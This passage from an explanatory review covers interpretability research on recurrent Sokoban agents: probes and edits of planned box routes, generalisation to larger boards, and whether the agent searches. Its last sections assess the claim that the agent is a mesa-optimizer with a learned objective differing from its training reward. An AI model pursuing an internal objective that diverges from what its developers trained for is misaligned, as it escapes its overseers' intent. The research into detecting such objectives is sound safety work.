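| FAR.AI agent, by hand | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| FAR.AI agent, by rule | 31 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
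| Second run | 21 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third run | 28 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth run | 27 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth run | 27 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

(The paper marks the second row "manual", but its numbers fit the rule's output and not the hand labels.)

The rule finds one and a half times as many box channels as the researchers did, probably because it includes some of the combined channels. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing the networks than for estimating how many box channels each one has. The five networks have similar counts, though the second run has only two long-term channels.

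The weights are better evidence than the counts, because the rule selects channels only by their activity and doesn't guarantee any pattern in the connections between them. In every network, the average weights between box channels for the same direction extend routes both forward and backward. The winner-takes-all pattern is less uniform. Taufeeque and colleagues write that "most" of the networks have it, but they count connections between directions that are "negative or weaker" than a direction's connection to itself, and a connection that is only weaker doesn't suppress a rival. They report no edits on the four extra networks and no test of whether routes retreat from walls there. The evidence that networks from other training runs build routes this way is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose and drop routes this way.

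### Networks of other shapes

Both teams also tried networks with different numbers of layers and ticks, and each trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. All of them play Sokoban:

| Network | Box routes readable | Plan improves during a pause | Loops that a pause removes | Edits change the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI DRC(1,1) | Yes, mainly for near moves | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
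| Cambridge DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Cambridge DRC(9,1) | Yes, in three layers | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| FAR.AI ResNet | Yes | Not possible | Not possible | Not reported |
| Cambridge ResNet | Yes | Not possible | Not possible | Yes |

DRC(1,1) does one layer computation before each move, while DRC(3,3) does nine. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on DRC(1,1) that reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted pushes in the near future well and distant ones less well, which fits the network's poor results on levels that need long plans. During thinking steps, the network's planned routes became longer and more accurate, and it stopped pushing the first boxes onto targets too early. But the levels it solved only with more thinking steps didn't have longer solutions, unlike those for DRC(3,3). Extra thinking steps seem to help this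 network avoid premature pushes without letting it plan much further ahead.

DRC(1,1) also walks in loops early in a game, and thinking steps removed about 60% of these loops, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues infer that more of its loops are accidents. They may be right, but each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) one tick instead of three, so some of the remaining loops may occur because it still needs more time. Its training was also unstable, and its learning curve didn't match the one from 2019, so some of its weaknesses may come from the training rather than the network's shape.

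The Cambridge team's two variants do nine layer computations per move, like DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Five thinking steps let DRC(1,9) solve an additional 0.8% of medium levels and DRC(9,1) an additional 5.3%. The 0.8% gain is small enough to be chance, although the probes' F1 scores for DRC(1,9) rose over the 45 ticks of the pause.

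In DRC(9,1), the probes read box routes reliably only from layers 6 to 8, and the agent's path only from layers 8 and 9. This order supports the idea that these networks plan the box routes first and then fit the agent's path to them. These results also show that a network can store such a plan without repeating its layers within a move.

The researchers repeated the edits in the levels that have both a long and a short route. In DRC(1,9), edits to the agent's path worked very well, and edits to box routes worked less well but clearly better than random vectors. The edits in DRC(9,1) required probe vectors at four times their normal strength. Box edits succeeded much more often in its layer 6 than in its layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. In the Cambridge agent, the best layer for reading box routes had also differed from the best layer for editing them,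 so a probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### Planning without memory

A ResNet can't improve a plan from one move to the next, so pacing would be useless to it. If it walked in a loop and returned to the same position, it would repeat the same computation.

The ResNet can still hold a plan within a single move. The FAR.AI team's probe read 1,024 numbers per square from all of the ResNet's layers and reached an F1 of 84.5%. The probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The F1 of probes on single layers improved over the first four layers but never exceeded 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a causally represented plan. By their definition, a causal claim also needs evidence from edits, but they report only prediction results for the ResNet and DRC(1,1).

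The Cambridge team edited its ResNet, which has 24 blocks of layers. Its probes for box directions improved until about the tenth block, and its probes for the agent's path improved until about the sixteenth. Each got worse after that. In pictures of four levels, routes developed from block to block much as they do from tick to tick in DRC(3,3). In one level, the arrows first pointed two boxes to the same target and then pointed one of them elsewhere. By the tenth block, the network had a workable plan for two of the four levels.

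Edits at four times the normal strength worked very well in the first block, for both the agent and the box, even though the probes decoded the plan better from later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network drafts its plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. Another possibility is that the first block, being so close to the input, mostly describes the board. Adding a NEVER vector there could then make later blocks treat floor as wall, so the network would plan around an obstacle that isn't there. This explanation fits edits in later blocks less well. In those blocks, the agent's path was still easier to change than the box routes, as one would expect if the network settles the boxes first.

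### Replications from 2026

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) used the Cambridge probing method on new Sokoban networks with one tick per move. They varied the number of layers and gave the shallower networks more units per layer to keep total computation per move about the same.

The researchers trained 3x3 probes to predict the agent's path on 3,000 games, then tested them on 906 levels that all four probed networks had solved. They set each probe's threshold so that about 93% of the arrows it predicted were right, and measured how much of the agent's future path it found. A four-layer network started with a more complete path than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. The two solved nearly the same share of levels. A one-layer network narrowed the gap with an eight-layer one but did not close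 it.

This supports the finding that the plan keeps developing from move to move. A probe's score tends to rise during a game anyway, but this happens with both networks, so it doesn't explain why the gap closes. The comparison excludes every level that any of the four networks failed, including any that a shallow network failed because its early plan was incomplete. Anokhin and colleagues made no edits and didn't probe for box routes.

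In these tests, memory made up for having fewer layers. The best one-layer network with memory solved 96.2% of the unfiltered test levels, compared with 4.6% for the best one without memory. A sixteen-layer network without memory solved 93.0%. The one-layer network without memory did poorly partly because a single layer can't carry information across the board in one pass.

Du and Chung's AI research agents worked on a trained network from the original study, so their results show whether others would draw the same conclusions from that network, not whether the conclusions hold elsewhere. The agents recovered about three quarters of the findings, doing best on what probes can read and less well on how plans develop and on edits. Chung is also an author of the Cambridge study, and the agents' language models are recent enough that the study may have been in their training data. However, two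 rival systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings, so exposure to the study in training can't fully explain the agents' results.

### Boards larger than 10×10

The last stage of the FAR.AI agent works on only one board size. To let the agent play on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage, which has about 800,000 weights, with a probe that has 135. The probe scores each of the four moves at every square and combines the scores over the whole board, mainly by averaging. On medium levels, it chose the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time.

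They then let the network play a public collection of older Sokoban puzzles, with up to 1,000 moves per level and often more than four boxes:

| Size of board | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side over 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side over 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides over 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest boards the network solved have 378 squares, nearly four times as many as a training board. It was trained only on 10×10 boards, so this is good evidence that it learned a procedure rather than memorizing solutions for boards of that size.

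The fall from 45% to 13% exaggerates the effect of size, because the larger boards also tend to come from harder sets. Three easy sets account for most of the successes on large boards. The published percentages imply that the network solved 56 of the 110 levels larger than 10×10 in these sets, and 55 of the 65 levels of 10×10 or smaller. Size still matters in these sets, but less than in the collection as a whole. Some failures may also come from the new last stage, which chooses a different move from the old one more than a fifth of the time.

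To isolate the effect of distance, the researchers built zig-zag levels, where the agent has to push boxes from the left side through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. These levels require few decisions but have a long route. The network solved every size up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onward, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

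Thinking steps should have helped if the network had only lacked time. Taufeeque and colleagues later found another cause. The activity marking a route weakens as the route gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking, routes faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the weights strong enough only for small boards.

To fix this, they multiplied the weights that act on the hidden states by 1.2 and left the weights from the encoded board unchanged. In a made-up example where each square of a route passes 80% of its activity to the next, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. The scaled network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25, where routes faded again.

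The paper gives two different values for the factor that solved the 40×40 level, 1.4 in the main text and 1.2 in the appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it also has a picture of the network failing on that level at 1.4. In the picture, the stored route is stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere on the board changes wildly from step to step.

A higher factor helps preserve long routes, but the made-up numbers suggest why raising it too far can do harm. At 1.4, each square would pass on 112% of its activity, so a route would grow stronger with distance until it reached the network's upper limit. A bad route at full strength is hard to erase because its squares keep reinforcing each other against the negative values that spread back from a wall. The actual network is more complicated, but Taufeeque and colleagues did find that it got stuck on wrong routes and could no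 longer backtrack.

The repair is a useful test of the weight-level account because the researchers used that account to choose which weights to change. Scaling all the weights, or only those between path channels, worked less well. The path-channel result fits a little awkwardly, since in the account those channels lengthen routes. The published successes are also on two constructed patterns, and the paper doesn't report how the scaled network does on ordinary levels or on the 484 large ones.

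### Mini PacMan

The Cambridge team also trained a DRC(3,3) network on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pill lets the agent eat ghosts for the next 20 turns.

The probe for the agent's approach direction, which had worked in Sokoban, detected little in this game, possibly because of the game's rules. Food starts on every open square and the agent has to eat all of it, so it will eventually step on nearly every square, and the label covers almost its whole future route. The agent can't settle most of that route in advance because it depends on how the ghosts move.

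After some experimenting, the researchers limited the labels to the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe could then predict fairly well which squares the agent was about to use, but predicting the direction of travel required a probe that also covered the neighbouring squares. The network may spread each direction over several squares, or it may store only a trail of squares, in which case a 3x3 probe can partly infer the direction from where the trail continues.

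In the published examples, the marked squares usually form connected paths that develop over several steps, as in Sokoban. But the paths often end at a pill or an edible ghost instead of covering the rest of the game, and the network changes large parts of them as it plays. It also seems to keep several paths active at once. The team calls these results very preliminary and reports no edits in this game, so the marked squares could be a forecast that doesn't affect the agent's moves.

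## Whether the agent searches and whether it has its own objective

Both teams agree that their networks store routes and act on them, but they have disagreed about whether the networks find those routes by searching. Bush and colleagues see "a strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search" in the Cambridge agent. Taufeeque and colleagues first concluded that the FAR.AI agent probably doesn't search, but in their later paper on path channels they describe the same agent as doing something much closer to a search. They also claim that it is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, which may differ from the goal of its training. The teams overlap, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three papers.

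### Searching from both ends

A bidirectional search explores forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two explorations meet. If there are three choices at each step and the goal is 12 steps away, a forward search may have to consider $3^{12}$, or about 531,000, sequences. Two six-step searches consider $2 \times 3^6 = 1{,}458$ in total. Bush and colleagues suggest that this efficiency may explain why DRC networks rival networks with a built-in forward search.

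The saving is probably much smaller in a DRC network. A convolution can grow a route in parallel with no extra computation, so growing it from both ends mainly saves time. A route that grows by one square at each end needs about half as many ticks as one that grows at only one end.

The network also differs from an ordinary Sokoban program, which searches through positions of the whole board, with the player and every box in a definite place, and can store each position separately. The network holds the candidate routes for all the boxes in one shared set of board-shaped grids. The resemblance that Bush and colleagues describe is therefore in how routes grow, and it doesn't show that the agent compares complete solutions to a level.

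### Why the FAR.AI team doubted that the agent searches

The FAR.AI team defines search as evaluating the outcomes of several plans and selecting the one with the highest value. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent replace one route with another, but they found no sign that it held two routes at once or compared them. They reported with "low confidence" that the agent does not search, and gave two reasons.

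One was that they couldn't find a separate value for each plan. They had trained linear probes to reproduce the network's estimate of future reward, and they measured how much of the variation in that estimate each probe explained. The ranges cover the network's different layers:

| What the probe reads | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| State of the whole board | 97.7–99.7% |
| State averaged over all squares | 95.2–99.5% |
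| State of a single square | 41.0–79.2% |

The probe does almost as well after averaging, which removes nearly all information about where things are on the board, so the team thinks that the probes count squares. Suppose a channel is 1 on every square where the agent will still step and 0 elsewhere, with an average of $m$ over the board's 100 squares. If the agent steps on each of those squares once, it has $100m$ steps left and will lose $10m$ points. At the start of a level, the total reward without discounting is then $14 - 10m$, which a linear probe can calculate from the average alone. For example, a 30-step plan gives $m = 0.3$ and a total of 11.

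If the network gave each candidate route its own value, the single-square probe might have shown high values along one route and low values along another. The researchers looked for this pattern by eye and didn't find it. This is weak evidence that the network has no such values, because training penalised the probe for giving different values to two routes on the same board. The network makes only one reward estimate for the whole board, so the correct answer in training was the same at every square.

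The other reason came from a comparison with A\*, a search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The team estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, counted in rows and columns. If the agent searched like A\*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* examines more positions. The paper's text reports no correlation, but the relevant figure's caption mentions a weak one.

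Even a complete lack of correlation would rule out very little. The distance estimate ignores walls and allows several boxes to share a target, so A\* may examine many positions only because the estimate is inaccurate. A\* also examines positions one at a time, and each additional box that can move freely multiplies the number of possible positions. The network, however, can extend routes for all the boxes in the same tick. The time a parallel method needs should depend more on route length, and levels with longer solutions did tend to need more thinking steps.

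Taufeeque and colleagues were right to have low confidence. They acknowledge that the agent might be searching with a different heuristic (a rule of thumb for what to try next), and they write that the rest of their evidence is compatible with search.

### What the path channels changed

The weight-level analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues removes one of the earlier doubts, because it shows two routes for the same box active at once. The probes could easily have missed this, since a box-direction probe gives only one answer per square and can't show both directions where two routes split. The team had also left the first five steps of every game out of its probe data, and one of the routes may no longer be active by the end of those steps.

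The analysis also shows that the network selects the route with the most activity, but it is less clear that the network evaluates outcomes. It selects the plan with the highest value only if activity reflects how good the outcome would be. If "value" just means whatever number determines the selection, the selected plan automatically has the highest value, and this part of the definition excludes nothing.

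Activity does reflect whether a wall blocks the route, which is an important fact about the outcome. It doesn't reflect the route's length, since a 13-square route beat a 7-square route in the level where the researchers had written most of both routes into the network.

The network may still be searching. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, tries everything it can reach in one step, then everything in two steps, and so on, and stops at the first path that reaches the goal. It finds a shortest path without comparing the lengths of finished paths, because shorter paths finish first. The FAR.AI agent usually takes the shorter route for the same reason. Computer scientists call this algorithm a search, although it fits the FAR.AI team's original definition only loosely.

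In their later talk slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search more broadly, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. By that definition, the agent does search for box routes, so much of the disagreement is about what "search" means. The researchers realised that the mechanisms correspond to the components of classical planning while they were writing up their results. In the acknowledgements, they credit this to Chris Cundy, a co-author of the first study, who insisted on a short takeaway.

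However, it is not known whether the network searches through whole solutions or only through routes for individual boxes. To solve a level, the agent also has to decide which box goes to which target, and in what order. A search through whole solutions might represent "near box first" and "far box first" as alternatives and compare where they lead. Neither team has shown that its agent does this. In the corridor levels, the Cambridge agent gives up an immediate reward once its path to the far box reaches the entrance. It may be comparing outcomes, but a local conflict between the player's path and the near box's route could produce the same change.

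The level in which the FAR.AI agent endlessly swaps two boxes on one target is evidence that it does not reliably search through whole solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an example of Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planning program works on one subgoal at a time and undoes one while achieving another. Each push makes sense for the box being moved, but an agent that compared complete outcomes should reject the loop, because every step loses 0.1 points and the loop never brings the level closer to completion. But the agent rarely fails this way, so the example shows a limit of its method rather than how it usually plays.

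### Activity as an estimate of value

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates total future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that activity in the path channels plays a similar role, because the extension kernels spread it along a route and it determines which route the network selects.

The analogy is easier to judge next to an actual value function. Suppose one box is left and every remaining step is a push. The agent pays 0.1 points per step and earns 11 points at the end, 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With the training discount of $\gamma = 0.97$, the value with $n$ pushes to go is

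$$V_n = 11\gamma^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is about 8.5 for a route of seven pushes and 6.5 for a route of thirteen. A value function that matched the training reward would favour the shorter route by about two points. The path channels contain no such difference. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their values don't capture plan length at all, and that the agent prefers shorter routes entirely because of how the extension kernels build them.

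Those kernels also favour straight routes over routes with turns, whatever the reward. Whenever a box turns a corner, the player has to walk around it to push from another side, which takes at least two steps and loses at least 0.2 points. A route with fewer turns therefore often loses fewer points, even when it has the same number of pushes. Activity does not reflect the length of a route, but it may partly reflect the points lost on turns.

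The network's most accurate value is its reward estimate, which reflects route length. But this estimate is a separate output, and the agent doesn't use it to choose moves or decide between routes.

In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call what they found "sort of a value function", which seems about right. Activity differs between blocked and open routes and helps determine which one the agent takes. To show that activity estimates reward more generally, the researchers would have to compare the activity of rival routes on many ordinary levels with the reward each route would bring.

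### The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as a neural network's training process. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. The two objectives might lead to the same behaviour on the training levels but different behaviour elsewhere.

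In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI described their work on the Sokoban agent as a first step toward automatically detecting mesa-optimizers, understanding their goals and modifying them. In the path-channel paper, they present the agent as an actual mesa-optimizer. They identify its planning process as the internal search and the activity in its path channels as the learned value function. As evidence that these values differ from the training reward, they cite the missing step cost, a difference they consider benign.

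How convincing the claim is depends partly on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues describe one as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The FAR.AI agent meets that description fairly well, since it builds routes to targets internally, drops blocked ones and acts on the result. But the description omits the original definition's requirement that the system represent its objective explicitly. The original definition also requires search, so the agent would not have met it if the team's earlier conclusion that the agent doesn't search had been right.

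Bush and colleagues' account of planning doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't require an agent to represent an objective of its own. So even if the Cambridge agent plans, it may not be a mesa-optimizer.

### A goal or a routine

The original definition requires an objective represented in the network, and it is hard to tell whether "get the boxes onto the targets" is one or only describes what the network's routine achieves. The FAR.AI team hasn't identified a separate score for boxes on targets that the network uses to evaluate routes. The goal seems to be built into the weights that start and stop routes at targets.

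A fixed routine can still be an optimizer. A\*, for example, is a fixed routine with a goal written in by its programmer. But the programmer can change the goal or the cost of a move without changing the rest of the program, and A\* will then find routes that suit the change. In the network, the same weights lengthen routes, erase them and favour straight ones, so there may be no separate part that one could change to give it a different objective.

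The positions of the targets vary from level to level, and the network can build routes for arrangements it has never encountered. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* similarly calls FAR.AI's earlier maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that its range of goals is too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban agent has a much harder task, but as far as anyone has shown, it also has only one kind of goal.

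Experimenters could test this by suppressing a real target in the channels that mark targets and adding a false one on an empty square, while leaving the picture of the board unchanged. If the network then built a workable route around walls to the false target, without any edited arrows, that would be good evidence that the target channels hold a goal for the route-building process. A failure would be harder to interpret, because every layer also receives the encoded board at each tick and could restore the real target. The published route edits don't settle the question, because they change how a box travels without changing the network's goal for it.

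The missing step cost is also weaker evidence for a different objective than it first appears. A chess program that overvalues its knights will sometimes make bad moves, but its objective is still to win. Similarly, the Sokoban network may use a quick, imperfect method of earning the training reward. It usually finds short routes, and it chose the longer one in a state the researchers prepared. An agent with a different objective should also give up reward in ordinary play, in a consistent direction, and keep doing so when it has more time to compute.

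The penalty for each step affects what these networks learn, since the retrained agents stood still more often when standing still was penalized less than walking. On the present evidence, the FAR.AI agent is a mesa-optimizer only in the broad sense that it learned to search for routes to a goal. The experiments don't establish that it represents an objective of its own, distinct from the reward.

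Training several agents that differ only in their step penalty would show whether the penalty is missing from the path channels. If a higher penalty made the turning kernels weaker relative to the straight ones, or made activity fade faster along a route, the network would be storing some of the penalty in the weights that build its routes.
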